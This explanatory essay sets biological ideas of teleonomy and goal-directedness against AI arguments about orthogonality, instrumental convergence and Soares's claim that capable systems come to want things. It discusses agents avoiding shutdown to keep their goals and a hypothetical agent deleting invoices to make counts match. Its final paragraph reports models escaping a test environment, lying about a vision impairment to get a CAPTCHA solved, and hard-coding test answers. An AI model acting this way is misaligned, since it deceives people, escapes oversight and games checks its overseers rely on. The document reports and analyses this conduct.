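# Intelligence and goal-directedness: teleonomy and whether capable AI must have purposes of its own

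## What intelligence, goals and teleonomy mean

Intelligence, as most researchers in artificial intelligence use the word, is the ability to solve problems and bring about results. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour keeps heading toward a particular end when circumstances change. People and many animals have both, so the two are easy to confuse. The difference matters in AI because some writers expect a sufficiently capable system to pursue ends that nobody gave it, while others see no reason why ability should bring ends with it. Biologists faced a similar problem decades earlier, when they wanted to say that a bacterium's movements serve an end without implying that it has foresight. They call this kind of end-directedness "teleonomy".

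A chess program shows why intelligence and goal-directedness need separate names. Stockfish is rated about 3700 on the Elo scale for chess players, while the human record is 2882. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* converts this gap into theoretical odds of a hundred to one in Stockfish's favor against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Yet when someone gives Stockfish a position, it only searches through the possible continuations, returns a move, and does nothing more until it is given another position. It does not look for opponents or try to stop an operator from closing it in the middle of a game it is winning.

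Stockfish is about as goal-directed as anything could be when it plays chess, since it wins against almost any defence, but the term describes it poorly in any other setting. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, an article on why the game-playing program AlphaZero cannot become a general agent, says that people who worry about AI often overlook this difference. They commonly assume that a very intelligent machine will also be a general agent, one "capable of action in many different contexts".

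### A measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is the best-known attempt to define intelligence for any system. Drawing on informal definitions from psychologists and others, they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted a definition that would cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots without depending on particular senses, environments or goals. An IQ score was unsuitable because it places a person relative to a population, and machines may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude.

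They then turned this into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is simply a number. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses each action in the light of what has happened so far. For an environment μ, let V(π, μ) be the total reward that the policy can expect to collect there, on a scale that stops at 1. The intelligence of the policy is then

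Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments that a computer could in principle simulate. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and one with a twenty-bit program a weight of about one in a million.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 4 bits and therefore weights of 1/4 and 1/16. A specialist that earns 0.8 in the simpler one and nothing in the other scores 0.2. A generalist that earns 0.7 in both scores about 0.22. The margin is small because the simpler environment has four times the weight. Over the full, infinite range of environments, a program that can only play chess would score very low, however well it plays. No procedure computes K for every environment, so the formula is an ideal that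 practical tests can only approximate.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification but accepts that the verbal definition resembles many others that tie intelligence to performance in decision making. The reward, not the weights, is the part of the formula that matters for the relation between intelligence and goals.

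Legg and Hutter reasoned from experiments on animals. An experimenter cannot explain a task to a rat and so guides it with food, and a machine may be no better at understanding instructions. They therefore use rewards to convey the task. They acknowledge that a poor result may then mean either that the subject could not solve the task or only that it never worked out what the task was. This approach makes the goal part of the environment. Their formula measures how much reward a policy collects and has no term for what the agent wants, if it wants anything. An agent with strong wishes that conflicted with the reward would do badly, just as a cat that prefers sleeping to pressing levers appears unintelligent in a lever-pressing experiment.

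A high score is thus evidence that the agent succeeds at goals set from outside, but it does not settle whether the agent has goals of its own. Showing that it does would take an argument that the definition does not supply, perhaps that the only practical way to collect reward in so many different settings is to have something inside that pursues it.

### How biologists came to speak of teleonomy

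Teleology is the explanation of a thing by the end it serves. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr writes in *The Idea of Teleology* (1992) that some form of it was the prevailing view of nature before Darwin. Natural selection removed the need for a designer, but a number of biologists still believed that evolution itself strives towards perfection. By the 1940s, according to Mayr, no competent biologist still believed in final causes of evolution or of the world as a whole.

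Animals and plants remained a difficulty, because their activities plainly do lead to ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* notes that most accounts since Darwin have tried to explain biological teleology naturalistically. Still, critics distrusted teleological language because they thought it covertly relied on theology or denied that physics and chemistry apply to living things. It also seemed to make a future state the cause of a present one, and to attribute human intentions to creatures that have none.

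The biologist Colin Pittendrigh thought that scruples about purposive language had made his colleagues slightly ridiculous. In a 1958 chapter he recalled that for a while they would say that a turtle "came ashore and laid its eggs", but not that it came ashore *to* lay them. He thought they had confused describing a mechanism as end-directed with claiming that the end causes the behaviour. He proposed that biologists call all end-directed systems "teleonomic", so that they could describe them this way without making the causal claim. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, takes this separation of describing from explaining to be the valid core of the proposal, although Pittendrigh was wrong to blame the causal confusion on Aristotle, who kept final and efficient causes apart. Hennig also found that the word was older than biologists supposed. The psychologist Floyd Allport had used it in 1937 for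 describing people by the purposes they seem to be trying to carry out, without assuming that a trait inside them drives the behaviour.

Mayr adopted the term and narrowed it. He called a process teleonomic if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program", and defined a program as coded or prearranged information that steers a process towards a goal. The program is material and exists before the process starts, so goal-directedness does not require a cause that lies in the future. A salmon swims upstream because its program already encodes the goal of reaching its home stream, and its later arrival there is not a cause of the journey.

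Mayr's programs can be quite flexible. A closed program has its complete instructions in the DNA, as most insect instincts seem to. An open program leaves gaps for experience to fill, so that a gosling inherits the tendency to follow a parent and learns soon after hatching which object to follow. Nor does it matter how a program came about. In the passages from Mayr's 1988 book that Junger (1993), in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*, posted to an academic mailing list, Mayr remarks that a lucky mutation, slow selection or individual learning would all serve equally well. (Whether genomes work like programs at all is another matter, and several philosophers of biology doubt it.)

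*Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis* (Mayr, 1974) compares two ways of describing a songbird's behaviour: the wood thrush migrates in the fall *in order to* escape the bad weather and food shortages of the north, or it migrates *and thereby escapes* them. Mayr thought the first wording was better, although cautious biologists prefer the second because it reports two events and their connection. "In order to" conveys that a program governs the migration and that the program is for escaping these conditions. "And thereby" leaves open why the bird migrates, and is no more rigorous about causes. The first sentence can be true even if the bird knows nothing about winter.

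The French molecular biologist Jacques Monod used teleonomy more broadly. In *Chance and Necessity* (1970) he made it part of the definition of life, saying that living beings, unlike everything else in the universe, are objects with a purpose or project. That project is to pass on the information characteristic of the species from one generation to the next. Whatever contributes to this counts as teleonomic, even the play of young mammals, which helps to hold the group together. Mayr complained that this use was so broad that teleonomy could no longer be distinguished from adaptation in general. Hennig compares Monod's teleonomic things to French bread knives, which are one kind of knife among others. Teleonomic things are directed at ends in the same sense as other end-directed things, but they are alive and their end is a particular one. Monod's definition therefore excludes a chess program,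 which has no species to perpetuate, while Mayr's leaves open whether such a program is teleonomic.

### A stone, a bacterium and a pride of lions

Mayr thought much of the confusion about purposes in nature arose because philosophers used one word for several different phenomena. He separated these phenomena into categories that form a rough hierarchy.

The lowest category consists of processes that merely reach an end state. A stone falls until it hits the ground, and a red-hot iron cools until it reaches room temperature. Mayr calls these processes "teleomatic" because natural laws produce the end state automatically. A stone's fall is perfectly predictable, but that does not make it programmed. Some critics had argued that by Mayr's standard the stone is "programmed" to fall. He replied that they would then have to say that a falling stone that happened to kill someone was programmed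 to kill.

Teleonomic processes are the next level up. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) gives the example of a bacterium that moves towards an area with more oxygen. Unlike with the stone, it makes sense to ask what this movement is for. On Mayr's account, the bacterium has inherited instructions that lead it there, and these can allow for disturbances along the way. The account doesn't require the bacterium to have any idea of oxygen.

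Purposive behaviour also requires an inner representation of the goal, which leads the animal to act to attain it. In *Changing ideologies*, an interview recorded in 1997, Mayr admits that he had long ignored purposive behaviour because it bothered him and he thought it was strictly human. Studies of mammals and birds changed his mind. His example is a pride of lions that splits in two to surround its prey, which he took as evidence of planning and considerable intelligence.

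Two further categories are not on the ladder. Adapted features, such as the heart or the eye, are structures and so have no goals, even when they carry out goal-directed activities. Okasha points out that one can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Mayr holds that cosmic teleology, the supposed drive of the whole world towards perfection, does not exist.

Mayr describes both the bacterium's movement and the lions' hunt as goal-directed, and Okasha calls the two behaviours species of a single genus. A teleonomic process lacks foresight, or at least does not need it, but it has a goal in as full a sense as Mayr recognises, so "teleonomic" should not be read as "fake" or "only apparently purposeful". Students of animal behaviour use "goal-directed" more narrowly, for what Mayr calls purposive. Mayr would call an insect's flight towards a lamp goal-directed,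 while they would call it a mere instinct. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the insect and still disagree about whether it has a goal, and much the same can happen with a language model.

Mayr never quite settled whether machines are teleonomic. In the passages that Junger collected, he says that a programmed computer can act purposefully and that an animal's genetically coded actions are no more or less purposive than the computer's. In 1974 he was willing to extend "teleonomic" to human artefacts such as loaded dice, but by 1992 he had withdrawn the suggestion and considered artefacts "only analogs". That change is reasonable for dice, which contain no program, but harder to defend for computers, because the same 1992 paper asserts a "strict equivalence" between the programs of information theory and those of biology and treats a program's origin as irrelevant to its definition.

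One of Mayr's remarks points the other way. Early writers on cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, had defined goal-seeking by negative feedback, the correction of errors on the way to a target. Mayr answered that feedback only improves the precision with which a system reaches its goal. The temperature of a house is determined by the person who set the thermostat, not by the thermostat. By that reasoning, Stockfish's goal would belong to the people who wrote it. But a bird did not write its own program either, and Mayr did not conclude that its goals belong to something else. Any difference between the two cases must come from something other than having received a goal from outside.

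### Any goal and no goal

The literature on AI usually starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures possible agents as points on a graph, with intelligence on one axis and final goals, which an agent seeks for their own sake, on the other. According to the thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", so a superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi, or making as many paperclips as it can.

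The thesis depends on a narrow definition of intelligence. Bostrom uses the word to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill can serve any end. He grants that some philosophers expect more of rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he does not care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man could still be an excellent planner and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense. He gives a similar answer to those who think some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, which is that a powerful planner might lack the ability to grasp them.

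The thesis also does not depend on David Hume's theory that beliefs alone never motivate, although that theory would support it. The thesis would hold if an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that could modify itself and strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

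Orthogonality is about *which* goal an intelligent agent has, and every point on the graph represents an agent that already has one. It might be stated as the claim that for any level of intelligence and any final goal, there could be an agent with both. People often confuse this with the claim that there could be a highly intelligent system with no final goal at all. Neither the "any goal" claim nor the "no goal" claim implies the other. Someone could accept orthogonality but reject the "no goal" claim, holding that every capable system must want something and that it might be anything, including making paperclips. Someone else could accept the "no goal" claim but reject orthogonality, holding that capable systems need not want anything, but that those that do will tend to want what is good as they grow wiser.

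The confusion matters because Bostrom also argues for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. For example, an agent whose final goal extends into the future will usually be better able to achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if it places no value on its own existence. This argument assumes a final goal and gives no reason to expect the same behavior from a system without one. The orthogonality thesis does not justify that assumption, because it too concerns agents that already have final goals. So whether capable AI will pursue ends of its own depends first on the "no goal" claim, which Bostrom's paper does not set out to decide.

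The strength of that claim depends on the kind of goal it denies. If it means that intelligence needs no end-direction of any kind, even teleonomic, Stockfish does not support it, because its play converges on a win from a vast number of positions. If it means only that a capable system need not represent its goal, the evidence has to come from inside the program. Stockfish contains the rules of chess and a method for scoring positions, and people may reasonably disagree about whether a position's score represents something wanted. The reading that matters most to the dispute about AI is that a system can be very capable without having any goal beyond its immediate task. Stockfish is a clear example, but its task is confined to chess. A system that did well across anything like the range of environments in Legg and Hutter's sum would meet many tasks in which gathering resources or staying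 in operation is part of doing the job properly.

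## Whether goals in living things are discovered or projected

Mayr assumed that a migrating bird has a goal and a falling stone does not, and set out to explain the difference. Most people who wrote about goals in biology between the 1940s and the 1970s made the same assumption. In 1977 the philosopher Ernest Nagel sorted their explanations into three views. On the intentional view, goal-directed behaviour comes from an agent's intention to bring something about. On the program view, which Mayr held, it comes from a program. Nagel defended the system-property view, that it depends on how the parts of a system are organised, whether or not the system is alive.

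Four cases can help test these views, because most of the participants would have agreed about them in advance. A tadpole developing into a frog is goal-directed, and so is a salmon swimming towards a home stream that has dried up. A marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl is not, and neither is a leg kicking when a doctor taps the knee.

### Feedback and the marble

The system-property view grew out of wartime engineering. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between their current state and a target state.

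Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to describe purpose using only an object's inputs and outputs. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and admitted that this was vague. Their more precise notion was negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the behaviour along the way. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, even though its designer had a purpose, because its movement does not head for any final condition. A cat chasing a mouse does more than simple feedback requires, because it runs towards where the mouse is about to be, while an amoeba only follows what it is reacting to.

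They also used feedback to explain a symptom of cerebellar disease. When patients bring a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings back and forth more and more widely until the water spills. A machine does much the same if it overshoots a moving target and then overcorrects. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

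Nagel relied on two signs of goal-directedness. A system is plastic if it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. His standard example was the water content of the blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent. If a person drinks or sweats a lot, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles adjust how fast they release water into it.

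But the marble is plastic and persistent too, since it rolls to the bottom from any side of the bowl and returns if someone pushes it. Nagel therefore added a condition, adapted from the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff, that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another. His example was the governor that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If someone disconnects it, the engine can run at any speed whatever the position of the governor's arms, so the two are related only because an engineer has linked them. The forces that displace a marble and bring it back are related by the laws of motion alone. Lee and McShea, in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, explain Nagel's contrast in terms of parts. When a target ship moves, several parts of the torpedo work together to turn the rudder, and nothing comparable happens inside a marble.

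Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tried several readings of the independence condition and found that each one failed:

- If it requires only two independent variables of any kind, it excludes the marble but admits a pendulum hanging from a rubber band, whose length varies with the temperature.
- If it requires two independent forces that restore the system, a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it will pass.
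- If those forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum fails, but so do the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the water in the blood and not to each other.

Nagel finally proposed that the system's own structure must make the corrections match the disturbances, so that taking the system apart would end the match. Bedau replied that a marble also stops returning to the bottom of a bowl if someone smashes the bowl. He concluded that the whole approach fails because it tries to define goals without any reference to value.

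One could instead accept the result and call the marble slightly goal-directed. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), leaves this option open, since persistence and plasticity come in degrees. But then nearly every process that settles into an equilibrium would have a goal, and faulty systems would have the wrong goals. For example, kidneys that reliably kept the blood too dilute would count as aiming at dilute blood.

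The salmon is a harder case for this view than the marble, because no extra condition will help. The fish cannot receive signals from a stream that no longer exists, or reach it by any route. Tugby explains why a defender cannot just say that the salmon would have reached the stream if it had still been there. A dog that paws at the door of a cave to get out might still stay if the door opened, because it felt the bitter cold outside. A defender could add that the dog's goal must not change in the meantime, but then the definition of a goal would use the word "goal".

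The system-property view handles the other two cases better. A developing tadpole corrects for many disturbances. According to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel himself used the knee jerk as a counterexample to Mayr, because the reflex is programmed but lacks persistence.

### Programs and intentions

Mayr's account easily distinguishes the salmon from the marble, because only the salmon carries instructions for reaching a destination. It carries them whether or not its stream still exists.

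Mayr did not see reflexes as much of a problem. He thought some, such as blinking when something approaches the eye, are plainly teleonomic. The knee jerk seemed to him an irrelevant property of certain nerves, just as heart sounds are irrelevant to the heart's work. He may be right, but this sorts reflexes by usefulness, which is not part of his definition of a program.

The definition is also circular, since Mayr explained goal-directedness by programs and programs by the goals they lead to. Identifying the programs independently would remove the circularity, but he acknowledged that biologists knew too little about their molecular basis and inferred their existence from behaviour. Nagel similarly objected that nobody judges a process to be goal-directed by inspecting its program. Okasha rightly replies that how people recognise a thing is separate from what makes it that thing. Water,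 for example, was H₂O before anyone could test for it. But this reply helps Mayr only if the programs exist.

Okasha doubts that genetic programs control the processes on Mayr's list. Genes play a crucial part in all of them, but the genome reacts to its surroundings, and whether a gene is active often depends on environmental triggers. The genome is therefore not a fixed store of instructions that starts a process and then runs it. Mayr's open programs do not solve the problem, because even a program completed by experience is supposed to initiate the process. So the tadpole, which looked like an easy case for Mayr, is uncertain.

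The intentional view, like Mayr's, needs no cause in the future, since a person intends to write a letter before the letter exists. It also allows for goals that cannot be reached, since people can want what does not exist. But it does not explain how a tadpole's development could have a goal, since a tadpole does not intend to become a frog. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield tried to include such cases by saying that people extend the idea of a goal to any process whose inner cause is sufficiently like wanting. Nagel answered that a tadpole's genetic material does not resemble a desire in any useful sense, and Okasha agrees that growing a body is not much like deliberately pursuing something.

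### Whether the cases belong together

Okasha then questions the debate's underlying assumption that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a class whose members share something that explains why they belong together. Biologists constantly speak of functions but seldom of goal-directedness. The supposed class is also very mixed, including embryonic development, the regulation of body temperature, migration, the writing of an article and the running of an engine. Knowing exactly how a salamander regrows a limb does not help explain how a salmon finds its way home. Psychologists also have evidence that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none, a tendency that could affect scientists too.

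He suggests that the members of the class may share only the reaction they produce in people. A firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and the production of immune cells all look as if something is aiming at a result, or as if somebody designed them to achieve one. If that is all they share, then people project goal-directedness onto nature rather than discover it there.

Okasha concludes that goal-directed processes form a real kind only if they share an internal feature, because similar behaviour is not enough. Besides the marble and the salmon, he points to human beings, whom nearly everyone wants to count as goal-directed. People often pursue a goal only briefly or give up at the first obstacle, so persistence and plasticity can hardly be what makes their actions goal-directed.

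Okasha thinks the most promising inner feature is a representation of the goal that helps to produce the process. It need not be conscious. Such a system could work by comparing its actual state with the state it represents, then changing its actual state to match. This would explain how a salmon can head for a stream that no longer exists, and why human plans belong in the same class as simpler behaviour. The tadpole is again a difficult case, because something in its genome would have to represent the adult frog, and it is more controversial to say that genes represent outcomes than to say that brains do. Okasha accepts that the account might end up covering a different set of processes from the one biologists and philosophers began with, in which case, he says, the original set was not a natural kind.

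Tugby doubts that representation can explain goals, at least for those who want a purely mechanical explanation. One such proposal treats the position of a thermostat's dial as its representation of the goal. But representing something that may not exist looks like an ability of minds, and a thermostat hardly has a mind. Tugby thinks that many organisms and other systems have powers that are by nature directed at ends, and that behaviour is only evidence of these powers. Okasha does not consider this possibility. It would account for the salmon, but anyone who wanted to know what a particular power was directed at would still have to look at the behaviour, which often fits several goals equally well.

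Other writers are much more confident than Okasha. Peter Corning and colleagues (2023) maintain that evolution has given living things a purposiveness of their own, and that teleonomy is therefore not merely apparent. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) similarly says that agency, the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment, "seems to be a real and general characteristic of living organisms". Its example is a film the biologist David Rogers made through a microscope in the late 1950s, in which a human white blood cell chases a bacterium among red blood cells.

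These claims conflict with Okasha's less than they appear to. He can accept that the white blood cell really does follow the bacterium, through a mechanism shaped by natural selection, but he doubts that the cell, the tadpole and the salmon share a further property. The film is good evidence against the view that directed movement in nature is an illusion, but it is no evidence that the cell's pursuit and the tadpole's growth are the same sort of thing. A general characteristic of life, comparable to metabolism, would have to be the same sort of thing in every case, and the John Templeton Foundation acknowledges that there is no widely accepted theory of what agency is. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, thinks that the ideas of feedback and programs were never likely to supply such a theory, because both model organisms on artefacts, whose purposes come from their makers and users.

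### Goals and functions

A goal is easy to mistake for a function. A behaviour's function, in the most common sense, is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, and that effect is often the goal as well. For example, it makes little difference whether we call attracting mates the function or the goal of a bird's dance.

The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of a behaviour can differ from its function. Some freshwater plankton change their depth over the course of the day. Wright said experiments with artificial lights would show that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. The function of the behaviour, he said, is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

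Okasha accepts the principle but corrects the biology. Light is the main cue the plankton follow, but they probably benefit from something else that varies with light, such as their exposure to predators. The goal and the function occur together in a lake, but an experimenter with a lamp can separate them. He is less convinced by Wright's further suggestion that a function may be a later consequence of reaching the goal. If reaching the goal brings about the benefit, selection has favoured reaching the goal too, and which step in the sequence we call the function is partly a matter of convention.

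Evolutionary biologists often talk about functions as if they were goals. They may say that honeybee workers eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha does not think that the bee wants anything, since its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. He still defends this way of talking, because a list of functions leaves out how the organism's traits work together. Most of them evolved because they contribute to the same result, the organism's fitness, so it is useful to treat the organism as one agent with one aim.

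That usefulness has limits. When a liver fluke infects an ant, the ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where it is more likely to be eaten by a sheep, which the parasite must enter to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging still serves the ant, but its climbing serves the fluke, and a biologist who looked for a single aim behind both would misunderstand the ant's behavior. Some male fruit flies have a similar conflict within their own genomes. Genes on their X chromosome destroy sperm bearing a Y, which spreads the X but leaves the fly with far fewer viable sperm. Even a goal that everyone regards as a metaphor can fit the facts well or badly.

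### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists who study animals are usually interested only in what Mayr called purposive behaviour. Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for telling such actions from habits. The goal criterion requires that the action depend on whether the animal currently wants its outcome. The instrumental criterion requires that the action depend on whether it causes the outcome, so that an animal changes what it does when food starts to come from a different action.

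Researchers test the goal criterion by making a reward worthless after an animal has learned to work for it. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) credit Adams and Dickinson (1981) with the first such result that used illness to devalue the reward. Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then, for some of the rats, paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which causes illness. When the lever was available again, these rats pressed it less than rats that had received the pellets and the injections at separate times.

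The lever delivered no pellets during this test. If it had, the result would mean little, because a rat that found a pellet disgusting could simply learn that pressing the lever now had bad results. Without pellets, the rat had to combine what it had learned earlier about the lever with what it had since learned about the pellets.

The 2005 study shows how much care the test needs. Balleine and colleagues taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, either pulling a chain and then pressing a lever or the reverse. After 15 sessions of working for water, the rats spent 30 minutes working for a 20 per cent sugar solution. Eight received the lithium chloride immediately afterwards. The other eight received it six hours later, a delay that in earlier experiments had left the sugar's value intact. While working for sugar, the two groups had acted at similar rates, performing the first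 action 5.8 and 5.5 times per minute and the second 6.9 and 6.5 times per minute.

The next day the rats had a 30-minute test without any reward. Those that had fallen ill straight after the sugar performed the second action less than the others (F(1, 14) = 11.9, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a hundred times). The groups did not differ on the first action. Applied mechanically, the goal criterion implies that these rats performed the second action for the sake of the sugar and the first out of habit.

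A second experiment suggested a better explanation. This time all the rats fell ill straight after the sugar session, and half of them then tasted the sugar again before the test, while the rest had water. Tasting the sugar again significantly reduced the first action but made no difference to the second. Balleine and colleagues infer that a Pavlovian process, a kind of learned association, influences the action nearest the reward, whereas the earlier action depends on the value the rat learned from experiencing the reward. A rat may therefore have to taste sugar again to find out that it now dislikes it.

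The test can therefore mislead in both directions. A rat that keeps working for a worthless reward may be acting from habit, or it may not yet have learned that it no longer wants the reward. A rat that stops may have a represented goal, or the simpler association may have weakened its response. The psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats stopped even without a second taste, which seemed to contradict the earlier results from Dickinson's laboratory. Balleine and colleagues point out that Rescorla's rats, unlike many of their own, did not have to push open a panel to reach the food, so pressing the lever was the last step before the reward.

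In other work, Dickinson reports that long training tends to turn a goal-directed action into a habit, apparently because the animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it does and how much reward it gets. Pressing the lever may therefore be goal-directed in one rat and habitual in another, even though the behavior looks the same.

### The spider that seemed to plan

Researchers can control what laboratory rats learn, but field biologists usually have to judge an animal's goals from what it does. The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing when a predator approaches its young, and adjusts the performance to the predator's position and movements. Carolyn Ristau, who studied this behaviour, argued that only a desire to lead the intruder away could explain the precision of the performance. Scrub jays delay hiding their food if other birds are watching,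 and Clayton, Emery and Dickinson attribute this to the jays' beliefs, desires and memories.

Okasha has some sympathy with such arguments. He thinks Dickinson's instrumental criterion is too strict, since an animal could act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn new causal connections. He prefers to ask whether the behaviour is so flexible and complex that no other kind of explanation is feasible. But people are poor at judging what simple mechanisms can do.

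*Portia* spiders show how an observer can mistake a simple rule for a plan. They make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to study the terrain carefully before setting out. According to the psychologist Louise Barrett, whose account Okasha follows, experiments have revealed that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision. Because of the way its surroundings are laid out, this rule takes it to the prey by the most direct route available. The rule explains the detour without a plan, but it doesn't settle whether the spider keeps some record of the prey while the prey is out of sight.

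Flexible success is therefore weak evidence that an animal represents its goal. The spider succeeds from many starting points and around many obstacles, which is what Nagel meant by plasticity, but it owes much of this to the regularity of its surroundings. Watching more successes would not reveal the rule it follows. Researchers learn more by arranging conditions in which the rule and the goal would lead to different behaviour, such as a scene in which the horizontal lines lead away from the prey. Devaluing a rat's food is a similar test, because a rat that presses the lever out of habit would continue, while one that presses it to get the food would stop. Okasha thinks no list of such tests is likely to be complete, because the link between what an animal represents and what it does is too indirect. He also thinks that Daniel Dennett may be right to deny any sharp line between real and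 "as if" intentions, but that this would not make every attribution equally good. Explaining the spider's detour by its beliefs and desires, for example, would be wrong about how it finds its way.

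## The view that capable systems come to want things

The *Portia* spider shows the risk of inferring a plan from success. One influential argument about AI avoids this risk because it makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He was answering people who had noticed that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, did not seem to want much, and who wondered when the researchers who had predicted goal-driven "agents" would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the time were also poor at long tasks, such as original engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact".

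Soares reasons that the world is large and plans keep going wrong. A system that switched to something new at every setback would rarely finish anything long, so one that does finish must keep returning to some target. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that an AI wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He borrows an example about a blender from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start talking about its goals, regardless of how it worked inside.

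This sense of wanting is very nearly Nagel's plasticity and persistence, and it also faces the problem of the marble in the bowl. Soares can accept the marble as a minimal case because he treats wanting as a matter of degree. The marble overcomes one kind of disturbance, while a chess program overcomes any move its opponent makes, though nothing that happens off the board. He thinks long tasks in the real world require a far greater ability to overcome disturbances.

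### An unforeseen failure

Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and see the results, to move 40,000 invoices from an old database to a new one. The agent writes and runs a script, but the new database rejects twelve invoices because of a problem nobody foresaw. The old system recorded local time, so when the clocks went back one autumn, the same hour appeared twice in its records. The new database treats the invoices from the second hour as duplicates of those from the first.

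The script worked as written, so an agent that only kept track of its script would now stop. To continue, it must keep track of the result it is supposed to produce, a complete set of invoices, and compare that with what it has. Then it needs a guess about the cause that it can test, for example by checking whether the twelve invoices share a date. It also has to remember what it has tried, or it will run the same script again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives a similar description of a typical task lasting several hours, in which someone debugs a complex system and each fix exposes problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts.

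The agent must also choose how to get around the obstacle. It could correct the times, or it could delete the twelve invoices from the old database, which would make the two counts agree and prevent the error. To reject the deletion, the agent has to judge it by its result rather than by how neatly it removes the error message. The agent may also need more disk space or permission to change a setting, and nobody will have listed these needs in advance either.

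A programmer who tried to avoid this by writing out a full plan beforehand would need about 3.5 billion branches for a task with twenty steps that could each turn out in three ways. Many of those branches would have to diagnose a failure that has never occurred. It is far easier to build a system that looks at what has happened and works out what to do next. People who accept the argument therefore expect the system to steer itself, and they doubt that a clever set of instructions could replace that ability.

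The twelve invoices also illustrate a second claim of Soares's, which he says he supports with even less argument. Suppose that in training the agent earned a reward whenever the two counts matched. An agent that steers towards matching counts would behave identically to one that steers towards complete records until a case like this one, where the first might delete the invoices. Soares holds that a system can succeed at a training target without wanting it. He expects a real system to pursue a messy mix of things that were correlated with the target, much as people want good food and company and have no particular wish to spread their genes. He therefore predicts that a capable system will have some target, but not which one.

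### Wanting without feeling

Soares does not claim that an AI's internal states resemble human desire. He and Yudkowsky maintain this position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's thesis is that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if they build it. The book has a chapter called "Learning to Want", and its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, explains that an AI may or may not have human-style feelings. Soares and Yudkowsky expect it to behave "as though it wants things", anticipating obstacles and staying focused on certain outcomes. Their argument therefore does not require machines to be conscious.

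The book's version puts more weight on how developers make these systems. Engineers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not anyone wants a docile tool. They give examples. OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix tests that did not work. An earlier OpenAI model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA and told the person it had a vision impairment. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of writing a program that worked in general.

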